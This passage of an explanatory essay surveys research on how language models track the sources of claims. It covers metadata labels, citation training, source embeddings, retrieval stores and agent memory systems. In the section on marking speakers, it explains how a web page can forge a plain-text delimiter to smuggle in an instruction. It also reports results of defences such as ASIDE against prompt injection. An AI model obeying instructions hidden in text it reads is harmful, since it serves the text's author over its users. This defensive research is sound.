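The instruction accounted for nearly all of the improvement. Adding the gate did not change GPT-4o's results and improved GPT-3.5-turbo's by only one question out of 50. But the instruction also made GPT-4o abstain on one of the ten answerable questions. The gate alone blocked none of the ten, but it requires several extra responses for every question.

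The gate looked more valuable in a second test, which asked 100 questions without supplying any documents and required the system to abstain on every one. GPT-3.5-turbo followed the instruction to abstain on only 62 of them, while the gate stopped all 100. A program that never answered anything would also have scored perfectly. The test measured whether the system kept to the evidence supplied, so it counted a correct answer from the model's general knowledge as a failure. All three models in the study are also several generations old.

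The gate performed worst when two documents disagreed, letting through 70 per cent of GPT-4o's answers to such questions. The model would pick one document's claim and repeat it consistently. The lowest values Hintsanen reports for these cases are 0.67 for agreement, 0.46 for rephrasing and 0.26 for overlap with the documents, which give an *S* of 0.54, just under the limit. The gate could not detect the conflict because its overlap score counts words found anywhere in the documents, regardless of which document they came from.

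## The view that every piece of text should carry a label of its source

Standard training, like Hintsanen's gate, pools documents without regard to their source. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Apple's Tim Cook. The web has both biographies of him and the joke that "Tim doesn't cook anymore", and standard training treats them as equivalent samples.

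Advocates of source labels think models confuse sources because training rarely links a claim to where it came from. They propose a provenance channel, an extra input that identifies the origin of each piece of text. Developers can add labels during training, so that the weights link a claim to its source. They can also add them at run time, so that a model can tell the user's words from text on a web page it has just opened.

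An equation in Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Steerable by Design*, makes the case for labels precise. Suppose all training text comes from Wikipedia or Reddit. Without a label, the model has to infer the source *f* from the text so far, and its prediction is a weighted average:

*p*(next word | text) = Σ *p*(next word | text, *f*) × *p*(*f* | text)

where the sum runs over the two sources. Say that after a mention of the seahorse emoji, the word "exists" has a probability of 0.05 on Wikipedia and 0.60 on Reddit. If the earlier text makes Wikipedia 90 per cent likely, the model gives "exists" a probability of 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.60, or 0.105. A few chatty sentences that cut Wikipedia's share to 30 per cent raise the figure to 0.435, though nobody has offered any evidence about emojis. A fixed Wikipedia label removes the second factor and keeps the probability at 0.05, if nothing else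 changes.

### Training a model to cite what it read

The most literal version of the proposal gives every training document an identifier and teaches the model to cite it. In an early test, *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) tried this with TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights. They generated 100,000 short documents of facts about invented people, such as where Lora Johnston works. Each document covered two to four people, and each fact appeared in only one document. A document's identifier joined the first three letters of each person's surname, so one about Brown, Goodwin, Austin and Johnston became *bro-goo-aus-joh*.

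The researchers trained the model further on these documents and counted the identifier's tokens in the loss like any others. With the identifier at the end, the loss on a document is

−ln *P*(text) − ln *P*(identifier | text)

They then tuned the model on questions about half of the documents, with each answer followed by the right identifier. They tested it with questions about the other half, which it had read but never practised citing.

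Placing the identifier once, at the beginning or the end, gave poor citations. The formula suggests that the end fails because the model learns to predict the identifier from the whole document but is tested with only one question and one answer. Repeating the identifier after every sentence worked much better. The model answered 88.8 per cent of the questions correctly, and its top citation was the right document for 47.3 per cent of those correct answers. The citation figure was 39.8 per cent with random eight-digit identifiers.

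The surnames gave the model a hint, but it was not simply copying them. When Khalifa and colleagues compared questions about different people with the same surname, the model's ten most likely identifiers hardly overlapped. A score near one half is therefore impressive for a choice among so many documents, but it would be less impressive to a user. The software let the model produce only identifiers that existed, so each wrong citation pointed to a real document and looked as sound as a right one.

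The model could also cite well with a single identifier at the end if, after answering, it recited the rest of the document before producing the identifier. This resembles recollection more closely than anything in the probe experiments, because the model recovers the context of a fact and uses it to identify the source. The recitation also makes every answer longer.

All these results depended on data augmentation, which here meant showing the model three versions of each document with the sentences in different orders. Copying a fact into several different documents improved the answers but not the citations. This suggests that the size of the web alone may not teach models to cite correctly, because the web mostly repeats facts across different documents and only rarely repeats the same document rearranged.

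### Web addresses as labels

A web address is an easier label to obtain, because the collectors of web text usually have it already. Gao and colleagues put the name of the website, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each training document. They computed the loss only on the document, so the model learned to predict text given its source. Unlike source-aware training, this procedure did not teach the model to work backwards from a claim to its source.

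A model with 1.6 billion weights, trained this way on 160 billion tokens, matched the average test score of an ordinary model trained on 240 billion. The last tenth of the training used no addresses. That step mattered: a model that had always seen addresses scored 50.3 on average when the test omitted them, against 55.7 for an ordinary model. (The researchers ran each experiment once, because of the expense.)

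The addresses also changed the model's answers. With no examples to follow, it scored 54.7 per cent on a test of common sense. Putting the address of a trivia site before the question raised this to 60.9 per cent, while the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, lowered it slightly to 53.6. Advocates of labels want this sensitivity to source. But when Gao and colleagues replaced every address with a random string during training, the model's average score was just as high. Most of the gain in efficiency seems to come from grouping documents by source.

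Other teams have since tested which labels help. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), addresses reduced the training text needed for a given score by 40 per cent, while quality scores and topic labels made no noticeable difference. In *Beyond URLs* (2025), finer-grained quality scores did speed up training, but combining them with addresses brought no further gain. According to the report on the large model *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), its developers also prefixed training examples with their content type, language, domain and source, for efficiency.

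Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, came closer to testing whether labels reduce confusion between sources, which faster learning alone does not show. They trained models on news articles with or without the web address, country and continent, then asked questions whose answers vary by country, such as which agency publishes the census. The model had to shift towards the right answer for each of two countries. All the models in the comparison received the country and continent in the prompt, so only their training differed.

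| Size of model | Trained without labels | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 6.04% | 7.78% |
| 3 billion weights | 21.36% | 24.13% |

Training with labels helped, slightly more so in the larger model. But at 3 billion weights, most of the switching also occurred in the model trained without labels, because the prompt included the country. For this task, supplying the context at run time mattered more than storing it in the weights.

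### Learning which sources to trust

A language model can learn whether a random string marks reliable text. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) tested this with two meaningless tags, and the model had to learn which one marked reliable text. The experiment used Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, and 4,000 famous people whose names were replaced with aliases.

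In the first stage, a definition with the reliable tag might give *xyz* as an alias for Cleopatra, and separate questions and answers about *xyz* would fit her. A definition with the unreliable tag might give *abc* as an alias for Socrates, but the answers about *abc* would not fit him. They might place him in the United Kingdom, for example. In the second stage, the model read only new definitions, some with each tag. It then answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 runs.

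The model had learned to absorb more from one source than from another, although the loss had no term that rewarded this. This is the best evidence that training labels could do more than sort documents into groups. However, when the researchers asked directly for the person behind an alias, definitions with a brand-new tag led to better answers than definitions with the reliable tag, and they could not explain why. The effect also weakened as they used more examples in each training step.

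The researchers also trained probes to identify, from the model's activations during a question, which tag had introduced the alias. The probes failed with the standard word order (tag, alias, name) and succeeded only when the alias came before the tag. A label can therefore affect how well a model learns a claim even when probes can't recover the label from the model's activations. Similarly, a person might trust a story more because it came from a good newspaper but not remember where it came from.

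"Reliable" in this experiment means consistent with the rest of the training data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that a model could also treat conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings as reliable if enough other text agrees with them. A forum full of people who misremember a seahorse emoji would look quite reliable by this measure.

### Marking the speaker at run time

The software that runs a conversation has a record of where each piece of text came from and can pass that information to the model. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes the usual practice, in which special tokens open and close each turn and assign it one of four roles: system (the developer's instructions), user, model, or tool (the output of a program such as a search engine).

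A delimiter written as ordinary text is weaker than a special token. If the software surrounds a web page with the phrases "BEGIN PAGE" and "END PAGE", the page's author can also write "END PAGE" and then add an instruction that seems to come from outside the page. A special token prevents this as long as the software never converts typed characters into one. But it marks only the edge of a turn. Inside the turn, a given word enters the model as the same list of numbers, its embedding, no matter who wrote it. The model has to infer the word's role from context, and a long or deceptively written document can mislead it.

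A source embedding puts the label on every token. If *E*(*x*ᵢ) is the embedding of the token at position *i*, and *r*ᵢ is its role, the model receives

*h*ᵢ = *E*(*x*ᵢ) + *s*(*r*ᵢ)

where *s* is a list of numbers learned for each role. With two numbers per token, a word with the embedding (2, 1) and a user offset of (0.5, −0.5) would enter as (2.5, 0.5). The same word from a tool would have a different offset and enter as something else.

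*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the embedding instead. The method is meant to stop prompt injection, in which a model follows an instruction hidden in an email or web page that it should only read. It leaves instruction tokens unchanged. For data tokens, it takes the numbers in the embedding in pairs and turns each pair by 90 degrees, so that (2, 1) becomes (−1, 2). The rotation keeps the list of numbers the same length and adds no parameters to learn, but the model still needs some tuning to use it.

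They tuned six open models in this way and compared them with models that used either special tokens and a written explanation or a learned offset. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes at the input separated instructions from data perfectly with either the offset or the rotation. In later layers, the separation with the offset fell to about the level of the special tokens, while it stayed clearest with the rotation.

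The models' behaviour followed the same pattern. On one set of attacks hidden in text, the average success rate fell from 14.7 per cent with special tokens to 4.9 per cent with rotation, while the offset barely helped. On a harder set, the average fell only from 45 to 36 per cent, and the rate for Llama 2 7B rose. Removing the rotation from the hidden instructions alone nearly doubled how often the model obeyed them, so the labels themselves caused the improvement.

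Zverev and colleagues tested only two roles, in single exchanges. They think other rotations could mark further roles, but separating a user, a search result and the model's own words through a long conversation is a harder problem. Their tests measured whether a model obeyed a passage, not whether it could later report who wrote it.

Castillo and colleagues go further and give the labels a separate encoder. The part of the model that writes text reads from this encoder but sends nothing back to it, so no wording in the conversation can overwrite a label. Their labels describe the content of the coming text, but the same arrangement could presumably carry the text's source. The protection holds only while someone outside the model sets the labels, because by default the model predicts them from the text so far.

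### One sentence from three sources

The sentence "The old bridge collapsed on the night of 3 March" might come from a novel, a news report or an answer the model gave ten minutes ago.

| Origin of the sentence | Label during training | Label in the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Novel, pasted in by the user | Identifier of the book | User |
| News report, found by a search | Address of the newspaper | Tool |
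| The model's own earlier answer | None | Model |

If the novel and the report were both in the training text, the model will have learned to predict the sentence after either label. A user who asks whether the bridge collapsed supplies no label, so the model uses the weighted average in the equation above. Source-aware tuning might lead it to cite either the newspaper or the novel. A learned preference for newspapers would help, provided newspapers had agreed with other training text more often than novels had. Training labels cannot help with the earlier answer, because it was written after training.

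In the conversation, a source embedding would turn "collapsed" into *E*(collapsed) + *s*(user) in the novel, *E*(collapsed) + *s*(tool) in the report, and *E*(collapsed) + *s*(model) in the model's answer. Attention can then select the report and ignore the model's own words, which are not evidence that what they say is true. Such labels affect how models behave. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) kept a claim word for word the same and changed only the role around it, and this altered how readily models flagged the claim as an error.

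But if the user pastes in both the novel and the report, both carry the label "user". If the model then quotes the novel in a reply, the quotation carries the label "model". A role identifies whoever passed the words on most recently, so the link to the novelist is lost unless the software keeps a second label for origin. The role is also lost when the passage leaves the context window, whereas a stored record with a timestamp could survive.

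### Do models weigh the labels they read?

Most systems today supply the source in plain words, as in "according to the health ministry". Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models conflicting claims from invented sources. The models preferred governments and newspapers to individuals and social media. However, repetition, the usual cause of familiarity, could reverse this preference. Repeating the claim from the less credible source was enough, even though its label was visible.

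*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models made even less use of sources. The correlation between a source's reliability and how far models changed their answers was 0.03, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For the source's popularity, it was 0.07. Larger and newer models were better at recognising true claims, but no better at weighing sources. When prompted to rate each source first, the models changed their answers in ways that correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings and only 0.089 with actual reliability. So poor judgment of the sources was a large part of the problem. The design may also have understated the models' ability, because they had only a user's claim about what each source said.

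Stating the reliability outright removes the need to judge it. Suppose a predictor picks one of four options and is right a fraction *a* of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the other three. By Bayes' rule, its pick should multiply the odds of that option by

3*a*/(1 − *a*)

A predictor that is right 25 per cent of the time doesn't change the odds that its pick is correct, so it should be ignored. If a predictor is never right, its pick can be ruled out. But *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) found that Gemma and Qwen models moved towards the pick in both cases, and further when the stated accuracy was 1 per cent than when it was 5 per cent.

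The same source label can have very different effects in different models. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), a wrong hint misled Gemma in 1.3 per cent of cases when its source was described as 20 per cent reliable, and in 58.6 per cent when the source was described as 90 per cent reliable. Claude's rate rose from 2.6 to 20.3 per cent, while GPT-5.4's changed little. These figures measure responsiveness to the label rather than error, since following a source described as 90 per cent reliable may be sensible.

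### A language with labels in its grammar

Turkish past-tense verbs take one ending if the speaker witnessed the event and another if she inferred it or heard about it. English has no such rule. If regularly labelling sources in this way trained people to keep track of them, Turkish speakers should confuse sources less often than English speakers do.

Ünal, Pinto and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring sources of event memories*, tested speakers of both languages on events that they had either seen or only inferred from visible traces. People reported having seen events that they had only inferred, most often when the traces came close to showing the event itself. Asking them for the specific source did not remove these errors. The pattern was the same in both languages.

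This counts against the idea that making a model state its sources in every sentence would improve its memory for them. It is weaker evidence against labeling the input. A Turkish speaker chooses the verb ending by her own judgment, which may already be mistaken, whereas software can label the text before the model can confuse its source.

### The price of labelling everything

Much text has no useful label. A web address identifies the site but often not the writer. In the collection Gao and colleagues used, the top 2 per cent of addresses supplied 65 per cent of the text. The others supplied at most about a hundred documents each, which gives a model little evidence of any one site's reliability. Labelling each document with a short topic written by another model worked about as well as using addresses, but took some 1,500 hours of processor time, roughly as much as training the 1.6-billion-weight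 model.

The main difficulty with identifiers for single documents is tying each fact to its number. The numbers themselves can be short, since eight digits are enough for 100 million documents. But in the source-aware experiments, repeating the identifier after every sentence added about 80 per cent to the training text, and using three shuffled versions tripled the total, to about 5.4 times the text of one plain copy. Documents with more facts were also harder to cite. Khalifa and colleagues suggest labelling only sources already known to be dependable, such as Wikipedia. That would keep the added text manageable, but it would leave out the forums and rumours where a warning is most needed.

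Many documents mix fact and fiction. *War and Peace* describes Napoleon's invasion of Russia, which happened, and the life of Pierre Bezukhov, a fictional character. If the whole book were labeled "novel", a model that discounts novels would also discount the invasion. Labeling each sentence separately would avoid this, but somebody would first have to decide which sentences are true.

Labels also encourage forgery. Gao and colleagues made up factquizmaster.com, the address that helped on one of their tests. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a study of how to order search results by the reliability of their sources, recommends checking the content as well as the source, and testing these ranking systems against people who attach trusted labels to misleading text.

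A genuine source label doesn't show whether a claim is true, since a careful newspaper can print a minister's lie and attribute it correctly. The hardest test for labelling truth directly is Negation Neglect, the tendency of models trained on text that calls a claim false to absorb the claim anyway. Models can also trust a label too much. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers trained models from three families to accept whatever appeared inside a certain tag. The models then treated between 74 and 100 per cent of new claims in the tag as true, without citing the prompt as the source.

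## The view that records should be kept outside the weights

Even a well-labelled document leaves no separate entry in the weights, so nobody can look there afterwards to check its claims. Some researchers therefore want to keep particular facts and events out of the weights as far as possible. They would use the weights for language and general skill and put the facts and events in a separate store, in entries that people can inspect, date and correct. A search of the store could also return no results.

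Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, illustrate the division with a sentence about Napoleon's birth on 15 August 1769 in Ajaccio to Letizia Bonaparte. Knowing that everyone is born to a mother at some place and time helps a model with countless other sentences. The date, the town and the mother's name help with very few, and a model needs to see such facts many times to remember them reliably.

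The most important advantage of keeping records outside the weights is that a search can return nothing. A model gives some probability to every possible next word, whether the sentence is about the Moon landing or an invented bankruptcy, and none of these probabilities indicates that a record is missing.

### Searching for the nearest neighbour

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues described an early version of this idea, the nearest-neighbour language model, in *Generalization through Memorization* (2019). They ran a trained transformer once over a collection of text and saved a key and a value at every position. The key is the list of 1,024 numbers the model computes for the text so far, and the value is the next word. A sequence of *n* words therefore adds *n* − 1 entries (*You can't pick your neighbors, or can you?*, 2022).

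To predict a word, the program computes the key for the current text and finds the stored keys nearest to it. A neighbour at distance *d* gets a weight of exp(−*d*). The store's probability for a word, p_store, is the share of the total weight that belongs to neighbours followed by that word. The program then blends this with the model's own probability:

p = λ·p_store + (1 − λ)·p_model

The best λ was 0.25 for text that resembled the model's training data and 0.65 for a new kind of text.

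The results are in perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. On a standard Wikipedia test, adding the store reduced perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12 with no further training. In another comparison, a model trained on 100 million tokens scored 19.59. Adding a store of about 3 billion tokens lowered its score to 13.73, better than the 15.17 of a model trained on all 3 billion.

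Khandelwal and colleagues also trained a model until it had memorised its training text perfectly, which showed that the weights had room for the particulars. But blending that model with the ordinary one improved perplexity by only 0.1, while adding the store improved it by 1.9, so the particulars were more useful in the store than in the weights.

The store helped most with names, facts and near-duplicate sentences. One test passage describes a rugby tour that Joseph Warbrick organised, and breaks off at "Having made a significant impact on the". The model alone gave the correct next word, "development", a probability of 0.124, while the store gave it 0.998, nearly all from one other sentence about Warbrick and the same tour. A sentence about the impact of Glebe, a sports club, contributed almost nothing. The search found a specific passage that a person can open and read, which is closer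 to recollection than a high probability is.

### When nothing is on record

Suppose someone asks what month an old bridge collapsed, and the program retrieves three neighbours. In the first row below, the store contains a report of the collapse. In the second, it contains only reports about other bridges, and every distance is 20 units greater.

| | Distance to an entry ending in "March" | Distance to one ending in "May" | Distance to one ending in "June" | p_store for "March" |
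|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report on file | 0.1 | 4 | 5 | 0.97 |
| No report on file | 20.1 | 24 | 25 | 0.97 |

In the first row, the weights are 0.905, 0.018 and 0.007, so "March" gets 0.905 out of 0.930, or 97 per cent. In the second row, each weight is about two billionths of its size in the first, but dividing by the total gives the same shares. If the model alone gives "March" a probability of 0.10 and λ is 0.25, the blended probability is 0.32 in both cases.

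You therefore can't tell from the formula's result that nothing is on file, although you can from the raw distances (0.1 and 20.1). A program could check the nearest distance before blending and, if it exceeded a cut-off of, say, 2, report that nothing like this is on record. Khandelwal and colleagues built their system to predict words and did not test such a rule.

The check uses the best single match, which is what separated the stored item from the lure in the earlier example of familiarity as a sum. Loosely similar bridges in the store cannot add up to one close match, no matter how many there are.

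### Fetching facts instead of memorising them

Khandelwal and colleagues added their store to an already trained model, but other designs make lookup part of the training. Retrieval-trained transformers such as REALM (2020) and RETRO (2022) learn to predict text using passages fetched from a large collection. People can edit the collection without retraining the network. *Facts as Experts* (2020) proposed a memory of symbolic facts that people could fill from trusted sources. Many current systems use a simpler method, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which places retrieved passages in the context window of an ordinary model.

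Zhao and colleagues went further and tried to stop the model from memorising facts. They call the model an LMLM, and the first "L" has stood for both "large" and "limited". GPT-4o marked the facts in 1,000 documents, and a smaller model learned from these examples to mark the rest of a Wikipedia collection. This produced 54.6 million entries, each linking an entity and a relation, such as Napoleon and birthplace, to a value, such as Ajaccio.

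During training, each value appears in the text after a lookup request, but does not count towards the loss:

loss = −Σ *m*ₜ ln *p*(*x*ₜ | earlier text)

Here *x*ₜ is the token at position *t*, and *m*ₜ is 0 for the tokens of a fetched value and 1 for all others. Failing to predict the fetched value "Ajaccio" does not increase the loss, so training does not adjust the weights to predict it. The loss does increase if the model fails to write the request for Napoleon's birthplace. When the finished model writes a request, the software looks for the closest entry and rejects it if the similarity is below 0.6.

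A model of this kind with 382 million weights wrote short biographies that scored 31.9 on a measure of what share of their statements a trusted source supports. An ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same text, scored 14.0, and Llama 2 with 7 billion weights scored 34.0. The gain over the ordinary model is large, but about two-thirds of the statements still had no support, and a lookup can correct only the facts the model asks for.

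Separate facts worked better than whole passages on one test and worse on another. In a comparison of models with 355 million weights, the LMLM scored 23.9 on the biographies, while a model given four Wikipedia articles scored 20.1. On completing short factual statements, the model with the articles scored 75.8 per cent and the LMLM scored 58.7 per cent, possibly because whole articles cover more.

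In *KARLA*, Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026) start with a model that has already had ordinary training and a knowledge base compiled by others. They tested Qwen models with YAGO, which covers general facts, and PrimeKG, which covers biomedicine. To state the population of Paris, for example, the model writes a special token for "population" and then "Paris". The software pauses the model, looks up the pair and inserts either the figure or a token that means the lookup failed.

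This is the explicit empty result that the view requires, but KARLA then continues generating text from its weights. Crespin and colleagues trained it to do so by making one in ten lookups fail. The software can still identify which words came from the knowledge base, and a developer could make it abstain after a failed lookup instead. Without such a rule, a question about an invented event would produce a failed lookup and then possibly a confident guess.

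The guess might well be fluent. On passages generated from YAGO, KARLA's average perplexity was 5.89 with the knowledge base and 7.40 when every lookup failed. Ordinary models tuned on the same passages scored 7.03, so even without records, KARLA predicted the text only slightly worse than they did.

### Lookup tables made of weights

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes Engram, a lookup memory from DeepSeek and Peking University. Engram is a large table whose rows are learned lists of numbers, not readable facts. At each position, a fixed arithmetic rule called a hash turns the last two or three tokens into row numbers. The network fetches those rows and multiplies the result by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how well the rows fit the context.

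The researchers compared two models with 26.7 billion weights each, one of which had 5.7 billion of them in an Engram table. On two tests of factual knowledge, the table raised accuracy from 48.8 to 50.7 per cent (TriviaQA) and only from 19.2 to 19.4 per cent (PopQA). It raised the score on a reasoning test more, from 50.9 to 55.9. The researchers suggest that looking up common phrases leaves the early layers free for other work.

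With the table switched off, the trained model kept only 29 to 44 per cent of its scores on factual tests but 81 to 93 per cent on reading comprehension. Much of the factual knowledge had evidently moved into the table, though some of the drop may be due to disruption, since the network had never worked without the table.

Moving facts into a table does not turn them into records. Training adjusts the rows as it does any other weights, so they contain no list of the texts behind them. Different phrases can also share a row. The hash maps every phrase to some row, so a lookup always returns something, for "Turquoise Submarine" as well as "Yellow Submarine". The gate can shrink a result that does not fit, but Cheng and colleagues found it most active at the end of stock phrases and well-known names, such as "the Milky Way", so its activity is a sign of familiarity.

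*MLP Memory* (2025) describes a separate network trained to imitate a retriever over the whole pretraining collection. This network then helps a language model answer without retrieving any text.

| Design | What it stores | How it finds an entry | If nothing fits | Does the source survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour model | A context and its next word | Distance between keys | Returns distant neighbours | Yes, if the software keeps a link to each passage, but the blended probability does not show it |
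| Retrieval-trained transformer | Passages | Similarity | Usually returns the closest passages | The passage does, but the answer may depart from it |
| LMLM | Entity, relation and value | Approximate match | Rejects weak matches | The entry does, but it has no field for the article or date |
| KARLA | Subject, relation and object | Matched name and exact relation | Returns a failure token | Yes, back to the entry in the knowledge base |
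| Engram | Learned lists of numbers | Hash of recent tokens | Returns some row | No |
| MLP Memory | A network's weights | No lookup | Produces an output anyway | No |

*Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classes both the nearest-neighbour model and Engram as explicit memory, because each has a separate storage component with its own access rules. The category also includes modules that keep learning inside the network while it runs. The term is useful for describing architectures, but a buyer could not tell from it whether a memory can identify its sources or return no result.

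### Agents that keep a diary

Pairs such as Napoleon and his birthplace are better for storing lasting facts than for storing last Tuesday's conversation. To store conversations, developers of agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) often add a written memory that a program searches before the model answers.

Mem-α (Wang, Takanobu and colleagues, September 2025) has three parts. The first is a summary of up to 512 tokens that always stays in the context window. The second lists facts, and the third lists events with timestamps, such as "[9:15] Met Alice at café." A model inserts, changes or deletes entries as the conversation arrives in chunks.

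Wang and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 4 billion weights to do this well. After each run, it received a reward

*r* = *r*₁ + *r*₂ + β*r*₃ + γ*r*₄

where *r*₁ measures how well another model later answers questions from the memory, *r*₂ is the share of commands that worked, and *r*₃ rises as the memory gets shorter. For *r*₄, a further model checks that each entry suits its part of the memory. Training raised the average score on the validation tests from 0.389 to 0.642, above the 0.517 of GPT-4.1-mini using the same memory. No term in the reward depends on whether a recorded event took place.

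On a separate set of nine tests, Mem-α averaged 0.592. Wang and colleagues report 0.502 for a plain search of the raw conversation, although the nine scores they list for it average 0.532. In five of the nine tests, the system has to learn categories from examples, so the comparison is limited evidence about remembering events.

Mem-α scored higher on two of three tests of accurate retrieval (0.74 to 0.69, and 0.68 to 0.45) and lower on the third (0.52 to 0.58). On the third, it reduced 348,000 tokens of history to 127,000 and may have discarded details needed to answer the questions. Wang and colleagues left out tests of conflicting information because they found none that was realistic enough.

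*CAST* (Ma, Li and colleagues, February 2026) is a memory system modelled on the theatre. Each message has a speaker, a time, a place and a text. The program takes a message with its neighbours and adds it to an existing scene if at least two of time, place and topic are close enough to the scene's. It then files the scene under every person involved, as a main character if they spoke and a supporting one if others only mentioned them. A second memory stores general facts in a graph, following an earlier system, HippoRAG.

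The table gives the percentage of answers that a language model judged correct, averaged over five runs. The judge had instructions to be generous.

| Questions | CAST | HippoRAG | Plain search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations: open questions | 81.2 | 67.8 | 56.6 |
| Conversations: time | 68.2 | 63.9 | 31.2 |
| Conversations: several facts needed | 58.3 | 55.2 | 32.3 |
| Conversations: one fact needed | 54.6 | 54.3 | 36.5 |
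| News stories | 91.5 | 92.2 | 54.9 |

CAST builds on HippoRAG, so the difference between their scores roughly shows how much the scenes add. That difference is large only for open questions. When Ma and colleagues processed each message without its neighbours, CAST's score on open questions fell by 13.4 points, to about HippoRAG's level. Much of the gain may therefore come from keeping a question next to its reply. CAST uses the scenes only to move results up the list, so they cannot supply an event that the general search has missed.

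Ma and colleagues excluded the unanswerable questions from the conversation test, and those are the ones that would show whether a memory prevents false claims about the past.

### Similarity comes back at the search

Most of these systems find entries by similarity, so critics can argue that they only move the familiarity judgment from the weights to the search engine. Ma and colleagues themselves complain that such searches often treat similar items as identical.

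In one example from the nearest-neighbour model, a test passage says that a singer called Gauthier made her operatic debut in Pavia in 1909, as Micaela in an opera by Bizet. The store returned the correct word, *Carmen*, but the closest entry was about Gustav Mahler bringing new operas to a theatre, and none of the listed neighbours contained a record of the debut.

*Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) points out that an ordinary model does something similar at its last layer, where it compares the current context with a learned list of numbers for each word. The store compares the context with individual passages instead, so anyone who opened the closest entry would see that it was about Mahler and could reject it. Being able to check the entry is the best reply to the objection, but it works only if a person or a program does so.

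An exact address avoids part of the problem. KARLA has a separate token for each relation, so a lookup for a birthplace cannot return a place of death. But it still has to match the name. A similarity search finds ten candidates and a small model selects one, so an invented person could presumably be given a real person's birthplace.

Searching by similarity also doesn't account for time. *Episodic-Semantic Memory Architecture for Long-Horizon Scientific Agents* (Milosevic, 2026) simulates conversations in which a researcher sets a significance threshold of 0.05 in message 20 and tightens it to 0.001 in message 115. Plain search answered 80 to 85 per cent of questions about earlier facts but none about current values, because the old message matched the question as well as the new one did. Both values were stored, so the failure was in the search. Milosevic's solution keeps the last ten messages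 word for word, along with a running summary. It did better than search on numbers and dates but worse on history.

### When the weights override the record

A model may retrieve the right entry and still not use it. Crespin and colleagues note that models with retrieved passages in their context may ignore them, mix them with what they learned in training, or add claims that no passage supports. Zhao and colleagues found that irrelevant passages distracted small models.

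KARLA and the LMLM deal with part of this by having the software write the fetched value into the answer, so the model cannot replace it. Crespin and colleagues report that their models used an edited fact even when it contradicted the weights. But the model still writes the words around the value, so it could name the wrong winner of a battle without making a lookup, even after the software inserts the correct year.

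Leaving fetched values out of the loss should also weaken the competing memory, but can't remove it entirely. An LMLM can still learn a fact from any sentence where the annotating model didn't mark it. KARLA starts from a model that learned many facts before it was given the knowledge base, and it uses those facts whenever a lookup fails.

### A record certifies writing, not occurrence

Even if the search finds the right entry and the model repeats it faithfully, the user only has good evidence that somebody wrote those words. A perfect memory of the pasted letter in the earlier example would not show whether the company had gone bankrupt.

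Ma and colleagues illustrate CAST with a conversation in which the gap is easy to miss. In a dance studio on 8 May, Caroline says, "Gina told me her team won first place last night." The resulting scene contains the summary "Gina won the first place in dance". The conversation supports three separate claims:

| Claim | Time | Evidence in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Gina's team won | 7 May, place unknown | Caroline's account of what Gina said |
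| Gina told Caroline about it | Between the win and the conversation | Caroline's word |
| Caroline told Melanie about it | 8 May, dance studio | The message itself |

The timestamp and location apply only to the last claim. The summary states the first claim as fact and doesn't show that it came from Gina through Caroline. If Gina was joking, the memory now contains a prize win that never happened, with a real date and place attached.

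A more careful store would keep the original wording and have separate fields for who made the claim, the date of the event, and the date of the message. It could then attach a later correction, or show that two reports of the same prize both come from Gina and so count as one. This would preserve the evidence, but somebody would still have to judge what happened. Filling the store from trusted sources, as *Facts as Experts* suggests, means making that judgment in advance.

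A missing record can mislead too. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini store a conversation about condominiums, its list of events included the user's requests but left out the assistant's replies. The separate list of facts included tips on noise, but a search of the events would have found no sign that the assistant had answered.

A search that finds nothing shows that something doesn't exist or didn't happen only if the store is complete. Unicode publishes the full list of its emoji, so a failed search for a seahorse there shows that Unicode has no seahorse emoji. A search of forum posts would return many posts from people who say they remember one. Nobody keeps a complete list of private telephone calls, so finding no record of a call doesn't show that it never took place.

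## The view that models need an episodic memory of their own

A store of text can preserve a message word for word and still lose the occasion on which it was sent. CAST's summary lost the occasion by stating Gina's win as a fact, without saying that Caroline had reported it. Some researchers therefore want to give language models an episodic memory, which would record each event as it happens. A model with such a memory could answer "did that happen?" by retrieving the episode, however familiar the claim is.

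In *Position*, Pink, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue for episodic memory with the example of an agent that helps to maintain Linux, an operating system with over 40 million lines of code and decades of recorded discussion. Such an agent would need to know what the developers decided, when, why and with whom. The essay reports no experiments. It is mainly about keeping agents useful over long periods at a steady cost, so fewer false claims about the past would be a side benefit.

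### Five properties

Pink and colleagues define episodic memory by five properties, three of which concern how it works. It is *long-term*, so an agent can retrieve an event after any number of tokens. It is *explicit*, so the agent can answer direct questions about its contents and reason with them, which it could not do with a skill. It also forms after a *single exposure*, because many events in an agent's work happen only once.

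The other two properties concern what each memory contains. It is *specific to one instance*, so the agent can trace what followed from a particular action. It is also *contextual*, recording when, where and why the event happened. In people, semantic memory is long-term and explicit but lacks the other three properties, while working memory has all five except that it is not long-term.

Pink and colleagues rate the existing methods for language models as follows.

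| Method | Long-term | Explicit | Single exposure | Specific instance | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
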